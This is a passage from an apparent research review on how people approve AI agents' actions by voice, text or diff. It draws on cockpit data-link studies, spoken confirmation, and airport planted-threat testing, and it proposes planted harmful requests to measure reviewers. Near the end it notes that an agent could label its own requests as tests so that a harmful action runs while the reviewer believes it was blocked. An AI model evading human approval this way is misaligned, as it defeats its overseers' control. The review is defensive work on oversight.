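Lancaster and Casali (2008) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their simulator, text alone did worse than speech alone or speech with text. With text alone, pilots were also more likely to rate their workload as "high" or "dangerous", and they spent the most time looking down. An earlier account of the experiment, *Investigating Pilot Performance Using Mixed-Modality Simulated Data Link* (2004), reports that the researchers timed how long 16 pilots took to access, understand and carry out each message.

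Better synthetic speech may explain some of the disagreement, as Lennertz, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2012) suggest in *NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm*. In the 2004 study, ten people listened to two speech programs over loud cockpit noise before the flying began, and the researchers chose the one that was easier to understand. The pilots differed too, because Helleberg and Wickens used instructors qualified to fly by instruments, while the other experiment used pilots qualified to fly by sight. People with less practice at dividing their attention between displays may find an extra screen harder to manage.

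The choice of measure also matters, since one experiment scored accuracy and the other mainly scored time. But speech does not always produce faster responses. *Auditory, visual and bimodal data link displays* (Steelman, Talleur and colleagues, 2013) again compared speech, text and both. Pilots read back instructions about four seconds sooner with text alone than with speech alone, and about three seconds sooner than with both. A pilot can read a message faster than a synthetic voice can speak it. Speech alone also led to a higher workload and less accurate altitude control than the formats with text. Its only advantage was that pilots kept their heads up for about three more seconds per minute.

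Speech alone therefore did worse than text on most measures in two of these three experiments. Whether adding speech to text helps is less clear. Lennertz and colleagues tested this with 32 pilots in a Cessna 172 trainer. Each pilot flew once with instructions as text on a tablet strapped to the knee, and once with a synthetic voice also reading the text aloud. The voice reduced the time pilots spent looking down at the tablet. For messages that did not require a change of course or height, 24 of the pilots acknowledged about three seconds faster on average without the voice, but the other eight were much slower without it.

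Helleberg and Wickens had found no such saving in looking time when they added speech to text. The difference is most likely due to how pilots had to reply. In Helleberg and Wickens's study, pilots had to repeat every item, so most of them probably checked the screen even after hearing the message. In the Cessna trainer, pilots replied by pressing a button such as "WILCO" ("will comply"), so once they had understood the spoken message, they needed to look down only to find the button. The tablet's position may also have contributed, although Steelman and colleagues found that moving the text display made little difference in their simulator.

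*NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm* (Lennertz, Sparko and colleagues, 2015), a second report with the same title, tested 16 two-person crews in a Boeing 737 simulator. Adding speech reduced the time they spent looking down, as it had for pilots flying alone. Most pilots found the speech helpful and not distracting, though those from major airlines were less enthusiastic.

Looking down less helps a pilot who should be watching the sky, or someone who answers a voice assistant while cooking. A developer already looking at the screen would gain little from it and would still be interrupted. All these experiments give good reason to keep the text available when a request has several important details, whether or not a voice reads it out.

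Mixing voice and text can cause problems when messages come close together. Dunbar and colleagues sent airline crews pairs of messages, either five seconds or one minute apart. When a spoken message came five seconds after the crew had opened a text message, the exchange took longer and crews asked for clarification more often. In a similar earlier experiment, pilots flying alone tended to finish with the text before turning to the spoken message, which they then had trouble remembering. An agent that speaks a second request while its user is still reading the first could create the same problem.

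### Repeating an instruction and judging it

A readback shows that the pilot received the words, but not that the pilot considered whether they made sense. Suppose 5 of 100 clearances are bad, and a pilot reads all 100 back perfectly and accepts them. The readback error rate is zero, but the pilot has caught none of the bad clearances. The advantage of text in Helleberg and Wickens's experiment therefore does not show that pilots refuse more bad instructions when they read them.

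Aviation Week's *Countering Incorrect Flight Data in Flight, Part 3* warns of data link clearances that arrive too late or go to the wrong aircraft. Such a message may be legible, and its readback may match it exactly. The article recommends a "sanity check" before accepting a clearance.

In *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, Hahn and Hansman (1992) tested whether airline pilots would refuse unacceptable clearances. Each pilot flew ten simulated descents, with five clearance changes in each. Two of the five were meant to be unacceptable. One always sent the aircraft into bad weather, and the other gave it a faulty route, such as an approach to a runway that did not exist at the destination. The pilots received the clearances by voice, text or graphics.

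The graphical version resembled a diff. It drew the proposed route on the pilot's map in flashing green and orange, so it stood out from what was already there. New speeds and altitudes flashed beside the current ones on the instruments.

One bad clearance routed the aircraft to Boston through two points, DRUNK and TONNI. A pilot who heard or read those names had to find them on the map, imagine the line between them and notice that it crossed a row of thunderstorms. The graphical version drew that line on the map, which also showed the storms.

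Hahn and Hansman found that pilots detected errors best with graphics. This is the most direct evidence from aviation that the form of a request affects whether people refuse a bad one. It fits Larkin and Simon's argument that a display works better when it saves people from having to find and combine facts. Hahn and Hansman still recommend showing text and graphics together, because the two help pilots in different ways.

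The researchers scored how many bad clearances pilots detected, but not how many good ones they refused, so graphics may just have made pilots more suspicious. Pilots also had much more reason to be suspicious than on a real flight, because 40% of the clearances were intended to be bad. It was also not always clear what counted as bad. Hahn and Hansman excluded one kind of faulty route, a detour away from the airport, from their analysis of routing errors because real controllers often send aircraft on odd detours to space them out. One pilot said that crews flying into New York "expect anything".

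Hahn and Hansman also tested whether reading back a clearance helps pilots judge it. Repeating the words gives a pilot another chance to notice a problem. The researchers scored errors that pilots noticed at once separately from those they noticed only later. Readback seemed to have some value, but the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

An earlier experiment by Chandra shows why they varied the procedure separately from the format. Six pilots received 60 bad clearances in all. They had to read back the spoken clearances, but not the text or graphical ones, and only the graphical ones loaded automatically into the flight computer. The results hinted that automatic loading and skipping the readback made pilots worse at spotting errors, but the experiment couldn't separate these effects from the effect of using speech, text or graphics.

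When Hahn and Hansman isolated the effect of automatic loading, it seemed to help pilots detect errors. They suggest that pilots who didn't have to type in the clearance could think about where it would take them. The simulator may have exaggerated this benefit, because its keyboard layout differed from that of a real cockpit.

Lennertz and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Logsdon that found the opposite. Pilots accepted impossible instructions, such as a climb to an altitude below the aircraft, more often when they could load them automatically than when they had to type them in. The kind of error may explain the difference. A pilot who types an altitude has to deal with the number that is wrong, whereas typing the names of two points on a route doesn't reveal the storm between them and takes attention away from the map. The dialog experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues fits this explanation,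 since typing a publisher's name helped people notice that the name was suspicious. Neither aviation study tested the explanation.

The 2012 study by Lennertz and colleagues tested refusal differently. A controller canceled a descent by voice, and 30 seconds later the original instruction, "Descend and maintain 2,000", arrived on the tablet. The correct reply was "UNABLE". Half of the pilots received the outdated message as text and half as text with speech. The researchers had worried that a spoken version would be harder to ignore, but the pilots who heard the message were no more likely to obey it than those who only read it.

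This evidence is reassuring but weak, because each group had only 16 pilots. If about a fifth of each group had made the mistake, the margin of error on the difference would be around 28 percentage points. The pilots had also just heard an explicit cancellation, so they did not have to work out that the instruction was wrong.

### Consenting to more than expected

A sound instruction can still lead to harm if the automation carries it out in a way the pilot did not intend. Olson and Sarter (2001) studied this problem in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. Under management by consent, a machine proposes a goal or an action and needs a person's agreement before it goes ahead, as with an approval prompt.

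In one study, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while answering a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict. Pilots often failed to detect these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed the machine to go ahead.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, divide such conflicts into two groups. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself breaks another rule or is impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries out the task in an undesirable way. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts and missed them most often when the automation did more than they expected.

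Olson (2000) explains why with an example in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*. A controller moves an aircraft's landing to a parallel runway, and the pilot enters the new runway in the flight computer. On some aircraft, the computer then deletes all the altitude limits for the descent. Its designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would need a new descent plan. But the old limits still apply for a parallel runway, and the controller expects the pilot to follow them.

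The pilot checks that the computer has the right runway, and it does. This check would have caught a failure to change the runway. But the pilot has no reason to check whether the altitude limits are still there, because the request had nothing to do with them. According to Olson, pilots in highly automated cockpits mostly look for signs that the system is doing what they expect, rather than scanning all the instruments. To notice an action they did not expect, they need the display to draw their attention to it, which cockpit displays often fail to do.

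In one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed the error. Olson blames the layout, which was crowded with similar-looking numbers. The flight computer also shows only a small part of its data at a time, so pilots have to know that something is worth checking and remember where to find it.

Olson and Sarter also compared text with graphics. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, attributes poor detection to the type of conflict, time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation, and does not list the form of the display as a cause. This seems at odds with the advantage that Hahn and Hansman found for graphics, but their bad clearances were all faulty in themselves, and many of the faults would have shown up on a map. Deleting an altitude limit, by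 contrast, does not move the line on the map. Graphics may therefore help mainly when the picture shows what is wrong.

High trust in controllers went with poor detection of bad clearances, which is understandable. Low trust in the automation did too, which is more surprising because distrustful pilots might be expected to check more. Pilots who distrust automation may use it less and so know less about what it will do, but this is a guess.

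Time pressure and an unexpected action combined quickly in the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The crew had accepted an unplanned approach that left them little time to prepare. They meant to fly to a point called ROZO but entered "R", which the computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned nearly all the way around while descending among mountains. Olson reports that the crew took almost a minute to realize they were going the wrong way.

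Speech may affect approvals partly through time pressure. Helleberg and Wickens cite studies in which pilots started dealing with a message sooner when they heard it than when they read it. If a spoken request makes people hurry, it could lower their catch rate even when the words are clear. None of the cockpit experiments tested this directly.

People who approve an agent's actions face similar conflicts. A reviewer checking that an email will go to the right person will find that address but may miss an extra recipient, like the one Kodathala and colleagues tested. In Olson's example, any careful pilot would say yes to "Change landing runway?" A diff would also list the altitude limits that the computer was about to delete, which would give the pilot a reason to refuse.

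## Spoken confirmation by voice assistants and voice agents

A voice assistant confirms a request by repeating what it has understood, and the user has to notice any mistake. Researchers have studied these spoken checks since the days of telephone timetable services. More recent experiments have compared how people judge the same answers when they hear or read them. None of these studies involved people approving an agent's actions, so they provide only indirect evidence about approval.

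### Explicit and implicit confirmation

A voice agent asked to send money to Ana can confirm the request explicitly or implicitly. An explicit confirmation is a question asked only to check: "Shall I transfer 500 dollars to Ana?" An implicit confirmation states what the agent has understood and moves on to the next question: "Transferring 500 dollars to Ana. Which account should I use?" A user who answers "the joint account" has accepted the amount and the recipient without mentioning either.

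Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, studied both kinds in 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable services. In one call, a traveler asked for trains from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system asked on what day the traveler wanted to go from Eindhoven to Winsum. The traveler then had to correct the station as well as choose a day. The 20 participants responded to the systems' mistakes as follows:

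| Reply to a mistake | Explicit confirmation | Implicit confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3.4 words | 7.1 words |
| Said nothing | 3% | 10% |
| Said "no" or similar | 57% | 15% |
| Gave the correct information | 73% | 92% |

The last two rows exclude silent replies. A plain "no" fully answers an explicit question but makes little sense as an answer to "On what day?", so the final row does not mean that people notice more mistakes after an implicit confirmation.

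The study shows that correcting a mistake takes more effort after an implicit confirmation. It can't show which kind of confirmation lets more mistakes through, because Krahmer and colleagues excluded the cases in which a traveler accepted a wrong result. They excluded 44 exchanges, including interruptions and unrelated remarks. Their other counts imply that at most 34 of these were accepted mistakes, or about 18% of all mistakes, but not how many followed each kind of confirmation.

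Makers of voice software have long treated implicit confirmation as the riskier choice. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for developers, warns that users may not notice an error, or may feel unsure or reluctant about correcting it. It recommends explicit confirmation before a payment or any action the software cannot undo, and implicit confirmation only when the software's confidence level is high and a mistake would do little harm.

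An explicit question still doesn't guarantee a clear answer. In 6% of replies to a mistaken explicit question, the traveler said "yes" or something similar, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel" when the system had proposed Amsterdam Central. Another 37% contained neither a yes nor a no. An agent that acted on the first "yes" would buy the wrong ticket. A screen with two buttons does not have this problem. An agent also should not treat a pause as consent, because a small master's thesis, *An Experimental Evaluation of Grounding Strategies for Conversational Agents* (Zou, 2020), lists hesitation among the ways people reacted when a system repeated their words wrongly.

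Even a user who notices a mistake may fail to correct it. Krahmer and colleagues cite a finding that speech software misrecognized 16% of utterances that followed a correctly recognized one, but 44% of those that followed an error. People probably exaggerate their pronunciation when they repeat themselves, which makes their speech harder to recognize.

Some newer systems ask only about the words they are unsure of. In one example from *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), such questions cut the share of wrong words in a transcript from 41% to 2.4%. In another, the user spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O" and the system still wrote "Zoe". *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) includes cases where an unnecessary question introduced a new error. After any correction to a payment, an agent should therefore repeat the new details and ask again.

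The timetable callers also had an easier task than someone approving an agent's action. They knew where they wanted to go and only had to compare that with what they heard. A user who hears "Shall I send the report to the auditor?" may not know what the agent put in the report.

### One request, aloud and on a screen

Suppose an agent wants to pay a supplier and send her a file. A complete request might be:

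"I plan to pay Ana Ruiz 500 dollars from the business account and email her a file called March costs. The file lists her invoices and what two other suppliers charge. But you told me to show her only her own invoices. Shall I go ahead?"

That is 45 words when spoken. Hearing them takes 13.5 seconds at 200 words a minute, the standard text-to-speech rate in *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*. Reading them silently takes about 11 seconds at about 240 words a minute, a common estimate for English prose. Reading saves only a couple of seconds, but it also lets the user skip to the amount or reread the second sentence after the third. A listener hears each word once, in a fixed order, and has to ask for a repetition.

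More than 13 seconds is a long turn in a conversation, so a designer might want to shorten the request to "Shall I pay Ana 500 dollars and send her the March costs?" This version takes four seconds and keeps the amount, the first name and the file name. It drops the surname, the account, the contents of the file and the restriction, so the user can no longer tell that Ana would see her competitors' prices.

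A different short version would work much better, so brevity isn't the real problem. The agent could ask about the payment separately and then say, "This would show Ana what two other suppliers charge, and you said she should see only her own invoices. Send it anyway?" That takes under seven seconds. It requires software that can identify which fact matters, as the consequence screen of Hossain and colleagues did.

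Other details don't suit speech at any length. If the file had 300 rows of eight words, reading them aloud would take 12 minutes, but someone looking at a screen could spot an unfamiliar supplier's name in seconds. Words can also sound the same, and *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio* gives the example of "lost my sight" and "lost my site". In a payment, the agent would have to spell out names like Ana and Anna, or email addresses that differ by one silent letter.

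The same paper cites an experiment in which sighted people tried to find speech recognition errors in dictated text by listening to it at 200 words a minute, with nothing on the screen. They missed about half of the errors. The experiment had no group that read the text, so it does not show how much of the failure was due to listening.

### Hearing and reading the same wrong answers

The best direct comparison is *Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2024), which reports two online experiments in Germany with about 400 people each. Each participant received six answers to everyday questions, such as how to stop a nosebleed. Three answers were correct and three contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf. Half of the participants read the answers as search engine results, and the other half heard the same words in the voice of Amazon's Alexa. All participants then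 rated each answer's credibility from 1 to 7.

| Average credibility | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first experiment | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| Wrong answers, first experiment | 5.16 | 5.48 |
| Correct answers, second experiment | 5.84 | 5.94 |
| Wrong answers, second experiment | 5.24 | 5.56 |

In both experiments, wrong answers lost less credibility when people heard them than when they read them. Dividing the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers by the spread of the ratings gives a rough equivalent of d′, which was about 0.5 for readers and 0.3 for listeners in each experiment. Listeners were therefore worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They were also somewhat more trusting overall.

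However, readers also did poorly, giving the wrong answers an average credibility rating of more than 5 out of 7. The groups also differed in more than modality, because one believed it was judging a search engine and the other a smart speaker, and people may trust the two products differently. Credibility ratings also don't show how people would act, since someone who rates the wolf advice at 5 might still hesitate before following it.

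Gaiser and Utz also varied whether the answer named a source. In both experiments, listeners found answers with no source as credible as those from a respected one. Readers found unsourced answers less credible in the first experiment but not in the second, so it is unclear whether the effect is specific to speech. Even so, a listener asked to approve a payment may not think to question an agent that says "the invoice matches the order" without explaining how it knows.

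Utz offers two explanations in an article for the University of Tübingen. People in conversation tend to assume that what they hear is true, and they can't go back over speech to look for inconsistencies as they can with text. Gaiser later researched the subject for her doctoral thesis at IWM. According to the institute's account, *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), users of smart speakers rarely question the answers they get. Gaiser suggests interactive tools for checking answers, but warns that they work only if people use them.

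A voice may also make people more willing to go along with a proposal. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes experiments in which recommendations for products such as brownies, blenders and beer influenced people's choices more when they heard them than when they read the same recommendations. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 people used a simulated chatbot, and those who received its answers as text with speech thought it was more human-like than those who received only text. If people find it harder to say no to something that seems human, they would be less likely to refuse a spoken approval prompt, but none of these experiments gave people a harmful action to refuse.

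The order of information in a spoken request could also matter. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a review of research on conversational search, reports a possible bias towards the first and last results that people hear. It also reports that people prefer shorter summaries in audio than in text, although they can still pick out relevant results by ear. A cautious designer would put the restriction or the unusual detail at the start or end of the request.

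### What voice agents omit and what they have to say

Users can't object to something the agent never mentions, and AI models seem to mention less when they speak. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models the same account of someone who had been hurt in a quarrel. Each model received it 30 times as text in its chat interface and 30 times as a recording in its voice interface. All four models advised the person to get medical care in every text reply, but they did so in only 81 of 120 voice replies, ranging from 25 of 30 for Claude and Gemini to 10 of 30 for Grok.

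Shorter replies only partly explain the missing advice. Grok's typical reply shrank from 388 words in text to 42 by voice, but GPT's was about equally long in both, and GPT still left out the advice in 9 of 30 spoken replies. The study used a single scenario and concerned medical advice, not requests for approval. Even so, an agent may leave warnings out of a spoken prompt that it would include in a written one, so developers could specify which facts it must state.

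Some tests of voice agents now check for spoken confirmation. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) simulates calls to an electricity company. The agent has to read the email address aloud and wait for the customer to confirm it before switching them to paperless billing, and it has to state the terms before setting up a payment plan. Another AI model then checks the transcript and the record of the agent's actions, including whether the amounts were right and whether the agent stated them before the customer consented.

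These tests measure the agent and use AI models as callers, so they don't show how often a human customer would notice a wrong amount. The simulated callers considered 2,072 calls successful, but in 54% of those the agent had failed to do what the task required. That percentage can't be applied to people, but they face the same difficulty, because a caller who hears "your payment is recorded" cannot tell whether it is true. A written receipt drawn from the payment system would give them something to check.

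Asking customers whether they were happy with the call would not solve this. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska and Spina, 2024) found that people's satisfaction with a chatbot's answers depended mostly on whether the answers covered diverse viewpoints, not on whether they were factually correct.

### Speech with a screen

Showing a request on a screen while a voice describes it could combine the advantages of both. Cockpit experiments suggest that the text should remain available, but they used short, standard instructions. In *VoCa*, Ge, He and colleagues (2026) tried the combination in open-ended conversations. Their agent talks while it writes notes and draws diagrams on a shared canvas, highlighting the part it is talking about. Eighteen students and recent graduates used it in 251 sessions over five days for whatever they liked, including travel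 plans, language learning and shopping.

Sixteen of the 18 participants said they understood how the speech related to the changes on the canvas. But only 11 agreed that the two complemented each other, and seven sometimes struggled to follow both at once. The highlights helped several people, but one person found that the canvas lagged behind the speech, and another found that it ran ahead.

Participants complained when the agent said something useful without putting it on the canvas, because they could not find it again. One person who was learning Dutch asked the agent to write its examples down: "I cannot remember it just from hearing you say it." Another put the phone aside while the agent talked, then looked at the diagram. Since some users will only look and others will only listen, an approval prompt needs to show every important detail on the screen, even if the agent has already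 said it aloud.

Speech and screen can also contradict each other. In one session the agent said it would highlight something in yellow, but the highlight appeared in blue. That hardly matters for a color, but if a voice said "500 dollars" while the screen showed 5,000, it would be unclear which amount the user had approved. Software could prevent this by generating both the speech and the on-screen text from one record of the action, as Kodathala and colleagues propose for written prompts.

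VoCa revises the canvas by crossing things out or adding notes, and never overwrites what is already there. The result is close to a diff with a spoken explanation. One participant liked being able to see the crossed-out entries in a revised timetable, but others found the accumulated material confusing and wanted the agent to change the original.

Ge and colleagues let users choose between automatic turn-taking, where the system decides when they have finished speaking, and a button they press to start and stop recording. Automatic turn-taking was the default, but users chose the button for 83% of their turns. One user said that automatic recording left too little time to think. An agent that asks for approval aloud should give people time to think before it interprets their answer.

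The study had no comparison group and did not measure where people looked or how much they understood. Nobody had to approve or refuse an action. The study therefore helps identify how speech and a screen can get out of sync, but it can't show whether combining them helps people catch more errors than text alone.

### Where voice is the better choice

Many blind people already read by listening, often much better than experiments with sighted people would suggest. In *Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates*, Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner (2021) tested how well 1,409 volunteers could answer questions spoken at different speeds. Visually impaired people could generally follow faster speech than sighted people could. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, 92% of blind participants used synthesized speech every day, compared with 25% of sighted ones, and the blind participants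 preferred speeds between 250 and 780 words a minute. At those speeds, the 45-word request to pay Ana would take 3.5 to 11 seconds, so a designer would have little reason to shorten it for them.

A screen reader also gives its user more control than a voice assistant normally does. The user can go back a line, slow down or have a name spelled out. These controls give speech some of the advantages that make text easier to check, and sighted users could benefit from them too. A spoken prompt that plays once and then waits for a yes would be worse for a blind developer than a written request they can go through line by line.

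When a user is driving, cooking or unable to type, perhaps because of an injury, an agent that cannot ask for approval aloud may have to wait. Speech is adequate when the request is short, the details are familiar and the user can easily undo the action, such as adding milk to a shopping list. If the request involves a file, an unfamiliar recipient or a large payment, the agent could say that it needs approval and send the details to the user's phone.

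That arrangement makes good use of sound's ability to attract attention, which is a drawback in the cockpit but helps when an agent has been waiting for an hour and nobody has looked at the screen. The announcement should state how urgent the request is, but it doesn't need to include enough information for a decision. The voice interface should not accept a spoken "yes" to details the user hasn't seen.

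## Airport baggage screening and planted tests

Many airports routinely test screeners by inserting pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real hand luggage and counting how many the screeners catch. These planted tests can measure a catch rate during real work, which is otherwise difficult because real threats are very rare and a screener who misses one may never find out. A similar method could score people who review AI agents' requests by voice, text or diff.

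### How airports test their screeners

The industry calls the method threat image projection. The European Commission's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015) sets rules for it, under which a test works like this:

1. The system picks an X-ray picture of a threat from a library. If an airport wants the tests to count as on-the-job training, the library must hold at least 6,000 pictures of 1,500 different threats.
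2. The system merges the picture with the image of a passenger's bag, in no fixed position. Authorized staff set the share of bags that get one.
3. The screener sees the combined image, with no sign that it is a test, and either raises an alarm or lets the bag through.
4. A message then reveals the test, whether or not the screener caught the threat, and stays on the screen until the screener clears it.
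5. If the screener raises an alarm over a bag with no planted threat, a different message appears, so the screener knows that this was not a test.
6. The system stores the result under the screener's own login for at least 12 months.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work. The average catch rate at the European airport they studied was 88%.

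Screeners probably catch a smaller share of real threats than the 88% of planted images they catch. Riz à Porta and colleagues showed 600 planted images to 51 screeners, who rated 34% of them as unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object. In others, a weapon was where no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, their catch rate on the rest would be (88 − 34) ÷ 66, or about 82%. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on planted images also tend to do well in a certification exam.

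A good score on planted images also doesn't show that the whole checkpoint works. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners in undercover tests in the United States. The testers carried real objects through checkpoints, where staff can miss a threat in more ways than by overlooking it on an X-ray screen.

### Why people miss rare threats

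*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers searched artificial baggage images for targets. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Wolfe and other colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners in the United States. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how the screeners viewed five sets of X-rays, with many banned objects in the fourth set and few in the others. The screeners found a larger share of the objects in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

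Most of the change seems to be in the threshold rather than in sensitivity. Screeners who see few targets catch fewer threats but also raise fewer false alarms, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains, and they clear bags faster. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) calls this shift a consistent finding and notes that an earlier meta-analysis confirmed it. In the 2005 experiment, a rise of about 0.95 in the threshold c would explain the extra misses with no loss of sensitivity. If people had initially flagged 5% of harmless bags, the same rise would have cut that to about 0.5%.

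Haste does not fully explain the misses. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a study in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People raised more false alarms, as expected with a lower threshold for reporting a target, but they did not answer "target present" any faster, even though that answer was nearly always right.

Feedback also affects the threshold. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on road hazards in which people became more reluctant to report rare hazards only when they were told after each answer whether it was right. When hazards are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was no hazard. A developer who approves hundreds of prompts without seeing any damage gets similar feedback, which would encourage a high threshold. Feedback after planted tests should have the opposite effect, since it reminds people that harmful requests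 exist.

In most of these experiments, people had to find something in a picture, whereas a person reviewing an agent's request usually has to read it and work out what it would do. No experiment covered in the earlier sections varied only the share of harmful agent requests. The rarity of harmful requests could explain the low catch rate in Anthropic's coding trial, but so could poor wording, lack of interest or repetition.

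### What more frequent tests achieve

People catch more threats when threats are common, so planted tests might improve detection as well as measure it. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one worked. It added short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, during a long search that otherwise had few targets and no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms.

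In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the extra targets throughout the search instead, which is closer to what airports do. Students looked for letters, such as a T among Ls, and the planted targets improved their detection of the real ones about as much as a burst did. In a later experiment with 81 students, the catch rate for real targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. The improvement did not require feedback, but Becker and colleagues recommend it because it ensures that people see the targets they missed.

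The tests did not appear to increase false alarms. Becker and colleagues therefore suspect that the tests improved sensitivity, and their eye-tracking data show that people looked sooner at items resembling the planted targets. But false alarms were too rare to calculate d′. A lower threshold could have produced the same gain in catches while raising false alarms only slightly, for example from 1.5% to 2.3%.

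Students improved only at finding the kinds of target that the researchers planted. When they searched for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding O. A company that tests its reviewers only with suspicious payments might therefore make them better at catching those but no better at catching leaked files. The researchers deliberately chose very different letters, so testing reviewers on one kind of harm might help them more with related kinds.

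The experiments also used far more tests than most companies would accept. Becker and colleagues added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary trials, 25 of which contained a real target, so the share of trials with a target rose from 10% to 25%. If one agent request in 1,000 is harmful, reaching 25% would require about 330 tests per 1,000 real requests. At 16 seconds each, the median time for the short prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the tests would take about an hour and a half. Far fewer tests are enough to measure the catch rate, but nobody knows whether they would improve it.

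A second reviewer may be a better use of time than planted tests. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each scan. Having a second person review an agent's routine commands would take a lot of time, but it would be reasonable before a large payment or a change to a live database.

### Building tests for agent approvals

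The best starting point for a realistic test is a real request that a reviewer approved without trouble. The tester changes one fact that makes it harmful, such as the recipient of a file, the folder that a command deletes or the contents of an attachment. Everything else stays the same, including the agent's usual style. In the invoice example, the test could be a normal request to send a report to the auditor, but with raw rows in the file instead of totals. The reviewer must be able to find the user's restriction somewhere, or the test will penalize them for not knowing it.

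Someone other than the agent's maker should check the tests. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the library of planted images approved for British screening equipment. A company has no equivalent authority, but it could ask its security staff and an experienced reviewer who is not taking part in the tests to confirm that each planted request is harmful and believable.

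The tests should cover the actions that could do serious damage, including some that the company has never seen. People are particularly bad at finding very rare types of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched bags for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A single catch rate would hide such a gap, so the company should report a separate rate for each kind of harm.

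Airports also record false alarms over ordinary bags. The Swiss aviation security research center CASRA (2018) describes reports that list these next to the catch rate and the number of tests. To count false refusals by people approving agent actions, someone has to review a sample of the real requests they refused, because some will have been harmful and others harmless but unwanted.

The company can also plant harmless requests. In a study summarized in *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. If the company plants both harmful and harmless requests, it can measure a catch rate and a false refusal rate from cases with known answers, and these two rates are enough to calculate d′ and c.

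Unlike a planted X-ray image, a planted command could do real damage, such as deleting files, if the software treated it like any other request. The safest way to prevent this is for the approval software to create the test itself, without passing it through the agent, and never send it to the part of the system that carries out actions. As a backup, the test should use a fake address or folder that leads nowhere, in case the command runs anyway.

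The software has to handle the reviewer's answer to a test as carefully as the planted command. In Claude Code, for example, answering a test should not stop the agent's turn or create a lasting "don't ask again" rule. The software should reveal the test, keep only the score, and return to the agent's real request. It also has to prevent an agent from labeling its own requests as tests. Otherwise, an attacker could have a harmful action carried out while the reviewer believes it was blocked.

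### How many tests are enough

Suppose a reviewer catches 40 of 50 planted requests. The catch rate is 80%, but another 50 tests could easily give a different result. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the reviewer could be missing anywhere from one harmful request in nine to one in three. If the 50 tests cover five kinds of harm equally, catching 8 of the 10 tests of one kind gives an interval from 49% to 94%, which is too wide to reveal much about that reviewer's weak points. Pooling the results of 20 such reviewers gives 200 tests of each kind and an interval from about 74% to 85%.

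Comparing two interfaces takes more tests, because both catch rates are uncertain. The usual formula for the number of harmful decisions needed with each interface is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The two catch rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average. The value 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Catch rates of 60% and 70% require (1.32 + 0.56)² ÷ 0.1², or about 356 harmful decisions per interface.

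In the 80-person experiment, the two best text screens differed by about eight percentage points. Confirming a gap of that size would take about 460 harmful decisions per screen. Hossain and colleagues had 120, which gives only about a 30% chance of detecting a real difference that large. A comparison of speech, text and diffs would need three groups, and more if it tested each form with different wording.

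These figures assume that every decision is independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The standard correction multiplies the number of decisions by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

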